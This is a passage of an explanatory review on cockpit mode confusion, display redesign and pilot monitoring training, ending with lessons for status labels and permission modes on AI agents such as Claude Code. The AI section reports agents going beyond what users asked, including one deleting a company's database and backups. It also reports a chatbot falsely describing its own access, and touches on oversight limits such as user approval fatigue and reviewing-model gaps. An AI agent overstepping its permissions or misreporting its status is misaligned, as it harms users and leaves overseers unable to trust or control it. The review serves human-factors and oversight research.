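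The display seemed to help less in the tailwind case, which involved an automatic change between two similar VNAV labels. The display could predict the change, but only one pilot appeared to use the prediction. None of the pilots mentioned the increasing wind, with or without the display. Vakil suspected that they had too little experience with VNAV. For the last two problems in the table, pilots already had good information from the altitude scale or the control panel, and they kept using it.

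These pilots were volunteers who may have been unusually interested in new technology, and they knew their job was to report mode problems. When Vakil combined all seven cases, their explanations were somewhat better with the display, though the difference was significant only at the 90 percent confidence level.

NASA has continued to develop the idea. *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* describes a simulator study of a system that calculates the aircraft's lateral and vertical path for the next five minutes from what the automation is doing and is set to do. Thirteen airline crews took part in *Evaluation of Technology Concepts for Energy, Automation, and System State Awareness*, which covered displays of the current and expected automation state. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during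 transport operations*, compared a display called "Automation Does What?" with a flight deck modelled on the Boeing 787. Besides pilots' opinions, they collected flight data and eye movements, which could show whether a clearer display changes how crews monitor and fly.

### Redesigning the modes themselves

Better labels and pictures still leave pilots with many modes and complicated rules for moving between them. Some designers have tried to simplify the system itself.

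In the 1990s, Hutchins argued in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface* that text was a poor way to represent modes, because pilots have to work out from abbreviations what the aircraft will do. He replaced the mode control panel with a graphical display on which pilots would touch icons to select modes. Pilots would select and check modes in the same place, and both could point to the display as they discussed what to do. He installed a working prototype in a NASA simulator. His case for the design relied on theories about how people use objects around them to think. For example, pilots could see at a glance whether the needle on an old round speed dial was in the right range, without comparing numbers.

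Hutchins also reported that Southwest had dealt with the complexity of the existing modes by putting metal covers over the LNAV and VNAV buttons on its 737s so that crews could not use them.

Honeywell, a maker of flight management systems (FMS), reorganised the controls around air traffic control instructions. A pilot would enter an action and a target, such as a climb to a given altitude, instead of working out which modes to combine. The company told Norris, of FlightGlobal, that the FMS was hard to use because of its functions, not its interface. It described its new control language as "just a concept, not even a prototype". *Developing a Pilot-Centered Autoflight Interface* (2000) presents a similar approach, with an interface that builds on pilots' existing knowledge and mental models.

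Boeing's Boorman and Mumaw designed a system with only seven modes, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner. According to Rosenkrans, its labels describe the flight path in words such as CLIMB and LEFT TURN. Pilots use the same modes throughout the flight, including approach, landing and go-around, and for guidance on the ground. A line on the display previews the effect of a new target before the pilot commits to it. The display also makes clear whether the aircraft is following targets from the FMS or from the control panel, which some pilots get wrong with VNAV.

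This design addresses the causes of mode confusion more directly than a brighter box does. It has fewer modes, so pilots have fewer labels to learn and fewer transitions to miss. It should also help a pilot who only glances at the display, because CLIMB is harder to misread than VNAV ALT, which looks similar to VNAV PTH.

In 2006, Mumaw, Boorman and a colleague published an experiment that evaluated the new interface. Mumaw wrote in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021) that a handful of redesigns had removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. He helped create one of them, so he is not a neutral judge, but reduced errors are better evidence than small pupils or short fixations.

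Simplification has limits, because airlines asked for many of the existing functions. A designer who merges two modes has to remove a function or let the automation choose between them, and its choice may surprise pilots. Clear displays also depend on designers knowing everything the automation can do, because they cannot accurately label a mode they do not know exists. When NASA and Rockwell Collins used mathematical methods to explore a simplified model of a regional jet's system, they found hidden modes, pilot inputs the system ignored, and missing feedback about the current mode.

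### What the certification rule requires

In 2006, the FAA updated its rule on these systems, 14 CFR 25.1329, for the first time since 1964. While preparing the change, it called crews' lack of awareness of modes and transitions "a significant safety vulnerability". European regulators agreed on matching requirements.

The rule requires manufacturers to design the controls, indications and alerts so as to minimise crew errors and confusion about the automation. The aircraft must indicate the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions. (A reversion is an automatic change to another mode when the system can no longer do what the pilot selected.)

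The accompanying advisory circular describes an acceptable way to comply but is not binding. Rosenkrans quotes its advice that a change from armed to engaged should have an extra attention-getting feature, such as boxing and flashing, for perhaps ten seconds. According to the circular, aural alerts may also be warranted when the autopilot is struggling, for example because ice on one wing keeps pulling the aircraft to one side. The crew can then take over before the autopilot suddenly disconnects, a principle known as "bark before bite". The circular also lists past design mistakes that manufacturers should consider, including speed and heading knobs that feel alike and control panels whose layout does not match that of the FMA.

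The rule is still in force, and AC 25.1329-1C has replaced the 2006 circular. Neither document requires a manufacturer to show that pilots notice any particular share of mode changes. The circular's ten-second example closely matches Boeing's existing green box. The guidance permits better cues, but a manufacturer can satisfy it with a cue that pilots often miss, as they did in the 747-400 study.

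### Why airliners keep the old design

In the mid-1990s, Victor Riley, then at Honeywell, called for "revolutionary, rather than evolutionary" improvements to flight decks. Learmount, reporting this for FlightGlobal, expected manufacturers to keep building the same basic design for another 15 years or so, but a quarter of a century later, Mumaw wrote that the interfaces on the newest airliners had changed little.

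Mumaw blames economics, and names three obstacles:

- **Common type ratings.** A pilot needs a type rating to fly a particular kind of airliner. If a new version keeps the same rating as the old one, airlines can move pilots between them with little extra training. A very different interface could put that at risk.
- **Certification risk.** Regulators already know the existing design. A manufacturer that replaces it has to show that the new one is safe, and any problem could delay the whole aircraft.
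- **Training costs.** Airlines would have to teach thousands of experienced pilots a new system, often while still flying aircraft with the old one.

The 737 MAX shows the appeal of keeping new aircraft similar to earlier ones. Its pilots use the same type rating as pilots of earlier 737s, and its FMA still uses abbreviations and a green box.

The Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 can show a side view of the aircraft's vertical profile below the navigation map, which gives crews part of what Vakil's prototype offered. But these displays mainly show the path, altitude targets and terrain, and pilots still rely on the FMA to identify the modes.

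Economics may be only part of the explanation. The tests of new displays involved few pilots, short flights and, in some cases, participants who had never flown an airliner. No airline has published a comparison of mode errors with old and redesigned interfaces on otherwise similar aircraft. A manufacturer could also worry that pilots who switch between the two would make new mistakes, and accidents are so rare that the manufacturer might never be able to prove the redesign improved safety.

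Mumaw's "Plan B" is to leave the certified system unchanged and add a separate screen. This "interpreter" display would show in simple graphics what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Airlines could fit it to existing aircraft, and pilots could keep using the controls they know. But the display would not reduce the number of modes, and it would give busy pilots one more place to look.

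## Does training help pilots notice and understand mode changes?

Training can change how pilots use the displays they already have. Some training teaches pilots where to look, for example by having them copy an expert's scan. Other training teaches how the automation works, so that pilots know which mode should come next and can tell when a different one appears. Training in where to look might have helped the 747-400 pilots who never looked at VNAV ALT during the cruise, but not the nine who looked at it and did nothing.

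The best trials suggest that training pilots to think ahead makes them modestly better at catching problems in a simulator, but none shows that it helps them notice more FMA changes.

### Boeing's "simple but complete" mental model

Around 2000, Boeing was working on training and new displays, but it expected training to help sooner. In his London talk that year, Mumaw said that pilots moving to glass cockpits learned how to operate the automation but not why a mode existed or when to use it. Airlines expected them to learn the rest on the job, where they had no teacher and the automation gave too little feedback for them to work out its rules. As a result, they learned a few procedures but couldn't reason about unfamiliar situations.

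Boeing wanted to give pilots a "simple but complete" mental model, starting with vertical flight on the 757 and 767. Its training material began with practical tasks, such as an early descent, and the traps in each. From there, pilots could turn to pages on individual modes, such as flight level change, that explained what the mode was for, how it worked, when not to use it and which FMA labels to expect. Other pages covered ideas shared by several modes, such as the descent path that VNAV calculates. Mumaw recommended practising on a desktop simulator and discussing each exercise afterwards.

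Boeing was supplying material for airlines to use in their own courses. It planned to check whether the material improved pilots' performance, but had not yet done so in February 2000. Boeing does not appear to have published a result. NASA's 2020 review of monitoring training, of which Mumaw was the lead author, does not include a result from Boeing's check in its survey of aviation studies.

The closest evidence comes from a computer tutorial on vertical guidance that Feary and colleagues gave to MD-11 pilots. Among pilots who saw the ordinary annunciator labels, those who had taken the tutorial scored ten points higher on identifying the aircraft's current behaviour, but no higher on predicting what it would do next. The groups were small, so even that gain is uncertain.

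### Teaching pilots where to look

Pilots have a standard scan for basic instruments, but in their review for NASA, Mumaw and colleagues found no evidence of an equivalent for a whole modern flight deck, and wrote that "the search for a scanning pattern should end". They argue that the most useful display depends on what is happening, so a pilot who follows a fixed sequence will often look at the wrong one.

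Studies of good pilots also disagree on which scan pattern to copy. In one A320 experiment, the pilots who flew a manual approach most accurately looked at the attitude indicator longer than the others did. In a 737 experiment, ten pilots flew an automated approach that they should have abandoned, and the five who continued looked at the attitude indicator longer than the five who went around.

A direct attempt to teach an expert's scan also failed. In experiments by Bellenkes (1999), participants who were cued where to look did not control the aircraft any better, and they dropped the scan pattern when the cues stopped. Bellenkes then taught people with no flying experience how an aircraft responds to its controls, and they did much better than the pilots in the earlier experiments. This comparison is only suggestive because the groups took part in separate experiments. The participants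 also flew by hand with simple instruments, so the results are weak evidence about whether airline pilots could learn to check the FMA more often.

A later French study is more favourable to gaze training. In *Improving Airline Pilots’ Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance through Training*, Lefrançois, Matton and Causse first recorded 20 airline pilots flying an approach by hand. Those who failed to stabilise the approach looked too little or too much at various instruments. The researchers then taught pilots the gaze strategies of skilled colleagues, which they present as a way to improve both scanning and flying. Only 14 of the 20 returned for the second session, according to *Improving professional pilots' visual scanning and manual flight performance through training* (2021). A standard scan also makes most sense for manual flying, because the pilot has to keep correcting the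 same few readings.

Mumaw and colleagues suggest tying mode checks to outside events, such as a new clearance from the controller, because pilots can't rely on remembering to check. This should work well for modes the pilot selects, but it helps less with an automatic change that happens several minutes after the last clearance.

### Teaching pilots to think ahead

The European Union funded ESSAI (Enhanced Safety through Situation Awareness Integration), one of the few controlled trials with airline pilots. Thirty-two British, Italian and German pilots took part in two-pilot crews, eight of which received the new training and eight the usual simulator training. The new training taught pilots to seek information, anticipate threats and notice signs that they were losing track of the situation. It used a DVD, a navigation game played in the training room, and two simulator flights with detailed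 debriefings.

Every crew flew a test flight before and after training. On each flight, observers scored the crew from 1 to 3 on 18 or 21 events, for whether it noticed the event, understood it and thought ahead. The two groups scored about the same before training. Afterwards, only the ESSAI crews had improved, and they scored higher than the control crews. On the pre-flight briefing, however, the groups differed because the control crews got worse.

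ESSAI is stronger evidence than most studies in this field because its control group also had extra simulator practice. But Mumaw and colleagues don't report how large the improvement was. The scores also covered awareness of the whole flight, so they can't show whether pilots became better at reading the FMA.

Three other studies in the NASA review add something:

- **A day in the classroom.** Robinson (2000) taught eight crews about awareness and error management, then compared them with 35 untrained crews in a simulator. Understanding of modes was part of the assessment. The trained crews scored 96 percent for anticipating what would happen next, compared with 76 percent for the others, though Mumaw and colleagues found it unclear how Robinson had combined the data.
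- **Training built into procedures.** At a regional airline, Holt and colleagues (2001) wrote briefing and planning steps into one fleet's normal procedures and trained its pilots to use them. After a year, these pilots did better in evaluations than those of another fleet. In a second study, at a larger airline, crews who learned the steps separately from their normal procedures did worst of all.
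- **Altitude callouts.** Potter (2011) trained 11 helicopter pilots to call out when they were 500, 200 and 100 feet from a target altitude. They made more of these calls than 11 untrained pilots, but overshot their altitudes just as often.

The last result suggests that judging training by whether pilots do what the course taught them can be misleading, because crews could announce more modes without catching any more wrong ones.

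### NASA's one-hour course

NASA researchers later tested a course that treated monitoring as sense-making, in which pilots look for information to fill gaps in their understanding. For *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021) recruited 19 first officers who flew the Boeing 737 for a major US airline. The pilots had a median of 7,000 flight hours, and 17 had joined the airline within the previous five years.

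Each first officer acted as pilot monitoring on four simulated descents, two into Washington Dulles and two into Las Vegas. The captain was secretly working with the researchers. He made scripted mistakes and left it to the first officer to notice problems. The 15 challenges across the four flights included the captain selecting the wrong mode, clearances that were hard to meet, a false glideslope, and a request to extend the flaps at too high a speed.

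Ten pilots flew to Dulles, had an hour of training, then flew to Las Vegas. The other nine flew to Las Vegas before the training and Dulles after it. In the training, each pilot worked through slides with a trainer and learned to monitor in a cycle of deciding what they most needed to know, finding it and comparing it with what they expected, then deciding what to do. The pilots drew this cycle from memory and applied it to the flights they had just made. They also watched a clip of another pilot monitoring and described how to do it better. The course did not teach them how particular modes work or tell them where to look.

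The researchers scored each response from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal), and counted 3 and 4 as successes. After training, the average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23, and the number of challenges pilots handled successfully rose from 80 to 103. If the few missing trials count as failures, the success rate rose from 56 to 73 percent.

Thirteen pilots improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The pilots who did worst at first tended to improve most, but some of that would happen without training, because an unusually bad first session is likely to be followed by a better one. When pilots succeeded, they took about as long as before.

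It is less certain that the training caused the gain. The study had no control group, so practice on the first two flights could explain some or all of it. By the second session, the pilots knew the study was about monitoring, and they were flying with the same unhelpful captain. Billman and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a control group and the possible effect of returning to the same captain. They also tested pilots immediately after the course, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit would last.

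The averages look different when arranged by destination.

| Flights | Average score of pilots not yet trained | Average score of trained pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Dulles (8 challenges) | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| Las Vegas (7 challenges) | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the flights to Dulles. The training may have helped more with the harder flights, or the nine pilots who flew to Dulles second may have been better. The groups are too small to tell which.

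The experiment also tested a suspicion among the airline's instructors that the flight director's steering cues keep the monitoring pilot looking at the PFD. If they were right, pilots would look around more with the cues switched off on their side. On final approach, pilots instead spent more time looking at the PFD with the flight director off (49 percent) than with it on (41 percent), though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). They did equally well on the challenges either way.

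### Did the pilots catch the wrong modes?

Six of the 15 challenges involved an unsuitable mode. The table shows how many pilots failed each one, combining results from before and after training.

| Mode problem | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Captain stays in VNAV after the controller takes the aircraft off its route and clears it lower | 11 of 16 |
| Captain selects level change for a descent that needs VNAV | 9 of 18 |
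| Captain selects LNAV while the controller is assigning headings | 6 of 18 |
| Automation changes to vertical speed | 4 of 18 |
| Captain selects heading select when the aircraft should follow its route | 3 of 19 |
| Captain does not arm approach mode | 0 of 18 |

Only the change to vertical speed resembles the automatic changes in the eye-tracking studies. The aircraft was about to level off at 18,000 feet, with ALT ACQ on the FMA, when the controller cleared it to continue its descent. The captain began dialling in a lower altitude. On this aircraft, turning the altitude knob during ALT ACQ switches the automation to vertical speed mode, which does not manage the next altitude restriction on the route. Fourteen pilots noticed the mode and said so. Four did not, and three of their flights missed the restriction.

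Pilots found it harder to notice that a mode had become unsuitable. In the challenge they failed most often, the FMA correctly showed VNAV throughout. The pilot had to realise that VNAV would stop the descent at 14,000 feet, although the controller had cleared the aircraft to 11,000. A brighter box around new labels would not have helped, because the label did not change.

These results can't show whether the course made pilots better at detecting mode changes. Each pilot faced each challenge only once, so about half the group faced the change to vertical speed before training and the rest after it. The eye tracker recorded the whole PFD as a single area, so it could not show which pilots had looked at the FMA. A preliminary analysis of the eye data found no difference in where pilots looked before and after the course.

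No published trial appears to have measured how often pilots detect FMA changes before and after training. Billman and colleagues came closest, but their study included only one automatic change and had only 18 usable results.

### Eye trackers in airline training

Instructors can't easily tell what a pilot is looking at, so some airlines are interested in putting eye trackers in their simulators. In her 2024 review for the FAA, Sarter describes systems that include a headset that shows the instructor where the trainee is looking.

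In Flight Safety Foundation's *Eyeing the Eyes*, Emirates captain Mark Cameron gives the example of a pilot monitoring who looks outside when they should be watching the instruments. An eye tracker would reveal this, and the instructor could correct it. Cameron was speaking alongside a manager from Seeing Machines, which makes the trackers. Air France researchers Bonet, Dehais and Behrend explored a related use in *Expectations vs. observations*. They interviewed ten instructors about how pilots should behave and where they should look during a go-around, as part of a project to find gaps between procedures and what pilots do.

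There is little evidence so far that eye trackers make training more effective. Mumaw and colleagues searched the literature in 2019 and found no study that had tested this. The French experiment on manual approaches has since provided some support, but not for training pilots to monitor modes. After meeting airline representatives, Sarter concluded that eye trackers were promising but that the hardware, the procedures for using them and the displays for instructors needed more work.

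The NASA experiment suggests that eye-tracking equipment may still be far from useful for training pilots to monitor the FMA. The experiment used a Seeing Machines system designed for airline training, which technicians had calibrated for the simulator but not for each pilot. With this calibration, the system could generally distinguish looks at the PFD from looks at the navigation display, but it was not precise enough to separate the FMA from the attitude indicator. The data from two of the 19 pilots, one of whom wore glasses, were unusable.

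Individual calibration would help, but the instructor would still need to know what a good scan looks like. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, examined four of the NASA challenges and found that successful pilots seemed to shift their attention between displays to suit the problem. They questioned whether anyone could specify such patterns in advance and train pilots to follow them. A more modest use of eye tracking is to replay a pilot's gaze in the debriefing and ask what the pilot was trying to find out. That could reveal a gap in the pilot's understanding of the modes, even if the instructor has no correct scan for comparison.

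### What regulators ask for

In 2013, the FAA required US airlines to include explicit training in monitoring. Its circular on standard operating procedures, which Mumaw and colleagues summarise, makes the pilot monitoring responsible for the aircraft's current and projected flight path and energy "at all times". The FAA's 2022 guidance on flight path management does not specify how often a pilot should check the FMA.

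The UK CAA's 2013 guide gives trainers examples of good and poor monitoring, and lists subtle failures they can introduce in Boeing and Airbus simulators to see whether a crew catches them. The guide does not require airlines to use this material.

Sarter found that existing guidance tends to describe the desired result without explaining how to achieve it. One example is the FAA's call for monitoring "at all times." Mumaw and colleagues doubt that any pilot can concentrate on the flight path for an entire duty period, and would rather have crews plan their other work around the moments when monitoring matters most. For instance, a crew that expects a busy descent can finish its briefing beforehand and agree on which mode changes to watch for.

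## What do the findings imply for status displays on AI systems?

The flight deck studies suggest that a small status label does little to stop people misunderstanding an automated system, even when they are trained to read the label. This probably holds for AI agents too, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether users notice when an agent's mode label changes. The closest evidence concerns warnings and approval requests.

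An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files, running commands or buying something online. Its status indicators may show what it is allowed to do, which tools or data it can reach, and whether it is running, waiting or finished. (Drivers can also be unsure whether a driver-assistance system is steering, and chatbot users may not know that the company has switched them to a different model.)

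### The modes of a coding agent

Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, has six modes that determine what it can do without asking, according to the *permission modes* page of its documentation. In a terminal, a short label in the status bar shows the active mode.

| Label | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| manual mode on | Asks before most edits, commands and network access |
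| accept edits on | Edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder without asking |
| plan mode on | Researches and proposes changes, but normally cannot edit until the user approves a plan |
| auto mode on | Acts without routine requests, while a second AI model reviews its actions in place of the user |
| don't ask on | Does only what needs no approval, because the program refuses everything else |
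| bypass permissions on | Acts with almost no checks |

Some of these labels are easy to misread. "Don't ask" sounds like permission to go ahead, but it is one of the stricter modes. "Accept edits" also covers deleting files. The last three labels and "accept edits" all begin with the same double arrow, so a user who sees only the symbol can't tell them apart, just as a pilot who reads only "VNAV" can't tell which VNAV mode is active. A label's meaning can also vary between sessions. Plan mode usually blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but it doesn't in terminal sessions where the bypass mode is available.

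Users switch modes by pressing Shift+Tab. In plan mode, this normally exits the mode, but if a finished plan is waiting for approval, pressing Shift+Tab approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who presses it without noticing the approval request could start the edits by accident.

The mode can also change when the user has not pressed those keys:

- Approving a plan switches the agent to whichever mode the chosen approval option names.
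- If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the agent asks for permission again.
- An administrator's new setting can take a running session out of auto mode.

The second case resembles a Boeing leaving VNAV PTH when it exceeds a speed limit. However, Claude Code falls back to closer supervision, and the user learns of the change from a request that stops the work, whereas a pilot gets only a new label while the aircraft keeps flying.

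In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. The program displays a notice the first time this default applies. After that, the status bar is the main reminder that the agent now works differently for users who are used to being asked.

Other agents offer users similar choices. OpenAI's Codex has "Auto-review" and "Full Access" modes, according to Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default*. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant permission requests tended to be an AI guardrail, which users could not always control.

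### Do people notice notices?

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of warning users that an agent might be unreliable. Each of the 303 participants completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

| Warning | Participants who sensed a problem (percent) |
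|---|---|
| A notice shown once, at the start | 8.6 |
| A small icon and warning beside every response | 20 |
| An alert that stopped the work when the output was suspicious | 25 |

Only 24 percent of users who got the one-time alert reported anything unusual, even though they had to acknowledge it before they could continue and so must have seen it. The persistent icon, which is the most similar to a mode label, did five percentage points worse, a difference that could easily be chance. (Li and colleagues report two inconsistent sets of group sizes, but this holds for either set.)

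These were warnings about risk, not labels showing what the agent was doing. Two studies of banners have the same limitation. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated a disclaimer at the top of AI-generated information as no more influential than no disclaimer (3.11 against 3.12). *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a banner that stayed above a live chat, and a basic label identifying the system as AI made no measurable difference to what users thought of it. Users may have ignored the banner or already known what it said.

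### What happens when the agent asks

Unlike a label, an approval request stops the agent until the user answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

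For comparison, Claude Code users reject about 3 percent of all requests. Someone who rejected requests at random at that rate would catch about 3 percent of the dangerous ones. The testers were therefore paying some attention at first, but after 50 requests they did little better than chance.

Anthropic ran the study in support of its own product, and the testers had no real files to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on their own projects. Participants did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), approving 40 percent of requests that overstepped the agent's task when they decided on each action individually, and 46 to 67 percent under two other arrangements. They only had to supervise the agent, while the testers had programming to do, which may explain much of the difference.

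Users describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed, and 21 percent said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

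Approval rates alone prove little, because most requests are harmless. But Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. People may read plans more closely because they come up less often and concern the whole task, or they may have more opinions about plans than about individual commands.

### A reassuring status

Users can also read a status correctly but conclude too much from it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent while smart glasses tracked their gaze. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect, so the status showed a pass. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

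Participants failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed visibly, they readily found the fault.

A visible failure may also have briefly made people more suspicious. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a fault-free task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

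The gaze data was not a reliable guide to who was checking properly. People who fixed a fault made fewer fixations per minute on average than those who did not. But the 16 who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other averaged more fixations per minute on the task in which they fixed the fault. Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not.

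*Beyond Activation* (2026) had a more encouraging result with an assistant that appeared as a figure in augmented-reality glasses. Users activated the assistant by looking at the figure, which also showed when it was ready to listen. In 490 of 496 attempts, activation finished before the user spoke. This suggests that an indicator works well where the user already has to look. But the study did not test the assistant without the indicator, and some users might have waited long enough anyway.

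### Sounds, colours and pedals

Researchers tested ways to prevent mode errors in ordinary software long before AI agents existed. In Monk (1986), each keystroke played a sound that depended on the current mode, which cut mode errors by a third. Users did not have to look at anything, but they learned the mode only by pressing a key, which might already be the wrong one.

*The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) tested two signals that last as long as a mode is on. The experiment used a version of vi, a text editor in which the same keys type letters in one mode and move the cursor in another. Twelve experienced vi users and 12 beginners inserted text at marked places while a second computer interrupted them every few seconds.

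Each person worked under four conditions. They switched to typing mode either with a key or by holding down a foot pedal, and the whole screen either turned dark pink in that mode or stayed white. Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced errors, but the pedal accounted for about three times as much of the variation. The pedal also helped people resume work faster after an interruption, but the pink screen did not. The colour gave no additional benefit to experts who were already using the pedal.

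A second experiment, with 15 experts, tested whether the benefit came from using the foot or holding the pedal down. In some trials, people pressed a pedal once to enter typing mode and again to leave it. They made more errors with this pedal than with the held one and, by the stricter of two ways of counting, about as many as with the keyboard. The benefit therefore came from actively keeping the mode on by holding the pedal down.

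A pink screen is much easier to notice than a line of text in a status bar, so its modest effect suggests that smaller indicators may help even less. However, the editor had only two modes and the user made every change, so neither signal was tested on a mode that the software changes by itself.

### Does the comparison with flight decks hold?

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) likens users' surprise when an AI agent wrote files or sent emails without warning to the automation surprises that Sarter and Woods documented in pilots. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) relate agent failures to research on mode errors, but caution that this research concerned trained operators of automation with fixed functions.

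The displays and working conditions are similar. Claude Code's mode label is small, stays on the screen and can change without a direct command. The user is often busy with something else. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues about watching YouTube while an agent worked in the background. Supervising an agent closely has a drawback too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who oversaw screen-operating agents narrowed their attention too much.

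The most obvious difference between pilots and users of AI agents is training. Airline pilots learn what their modes do and practise using them, and a second pilot can catch their mistakes. Most people can start using an AI agent without learning its modes, so they might do worse. Familiarity alone may not help much. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents was unrelated to fixing hidden faults, while skill in the programming language did help. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the faults and beginners fixed 17 percent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

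A pilot can also predict much more from an aircraft's mode than a user can from an AI agent's. A pilot who understands ALT HOLD knows that the aircraft will stay level, but a user who understands "auto mode on" knows only roughly what the agent is allowed to do, not what it will choose to do. Of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, 261 involved an agent going beyond what the user had asked, and 38 involved users being unable to tell what the agent was doing. These counts come from published reports and do not show how common each problem is in everyday use, but they suggest that better labels would address only some of the failures.

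Some limits never appear in a mode label. In auto mode, a user can tell Claude Code not to publish any changes, and the reviewing model will treat this as a reason to block them. But that model rereads the conversation for each check, so if the program shortens a long conversation and the instruction is lost, the limit lapses, presumably with "auto mode on" still showing. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends setting a separate rule.

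The source of the information matters too. The FMA gets its labels from the system that controls the aircraft, whereas an AI model can write a plausible but wrong description of its own status. Wang and colleagues describe how Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63 percent of practitioners had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

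Finally, software can act much faster than an airliner. One coding agent in Wang and colleagues' collection deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, less time than Boeing's green box stays on the screen. No status label would have given the user much chance to intervene. But an agent can usually stop and ask before such a step, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying while the crew works out what it is doing.

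### Lessons that carry over

Several design lessons from the findings apply to status displays on AI systems, although most are inferences. The rate at which pilots miss labels does not transfer to AI users, and neither do callouts, which depend on a second trained person.

- **Block the most dangerous actions automatically.** Anthropic has tested this against human approval. Its reviewing model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study, compared with 13.6 percent for the testers. It still let through 116 of the 1,053, so an important limit needs a fixed rule as well.
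- **Interrupt the user rarely.** The tester study supports this, because refusals fell as requests piled up, but it did not vary the number of requests experimentally. It is an inference that a request to confirm a change of mode would work better if users saw few other requests. The best candidates are changes that give the agent more freedom and actions that are hard to undo.
- **Make risky modes temporary.** The pedal experiments tested this for text editing. For agents, it is an inference that users would make fewer mistakes if a mode such as "bypass permissions" lasted only while they held a key. Nobody could do that during a task lasting hours, and a mode that expired after a few minutes would not give the same physical reminder.
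- **Describe what the agent can do.** A label such as "can delete files without asking" would be clearer than "accept edits". This is an inference from the limited evidence for behaviour labels on the MD-11.
- **Take the status from the software that enforces it.** This is an inference from incidents such as the one with My AI. The program that grants or refuses access to a user's location can report that setting reliably, while the model may guess.
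- **Draw attention only to what the user has missed.** Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this with 25 military students supervising simulated drones. A cue appeared only if the student had not looked at an important change within three seconds. Students performed better with the cues, although 88 percent did not notice them. Using the method for AI agents is an inference, and few people work in front of a calibrated eye tracker.
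- **Test whether users understand the status.** As the VNAV ALT event showed, a look at a label does not prove that the person understood it. It is an inference that an agent's mode label needs a test in which researchers change the mode during a task and see whether users can say what the agent may now do.
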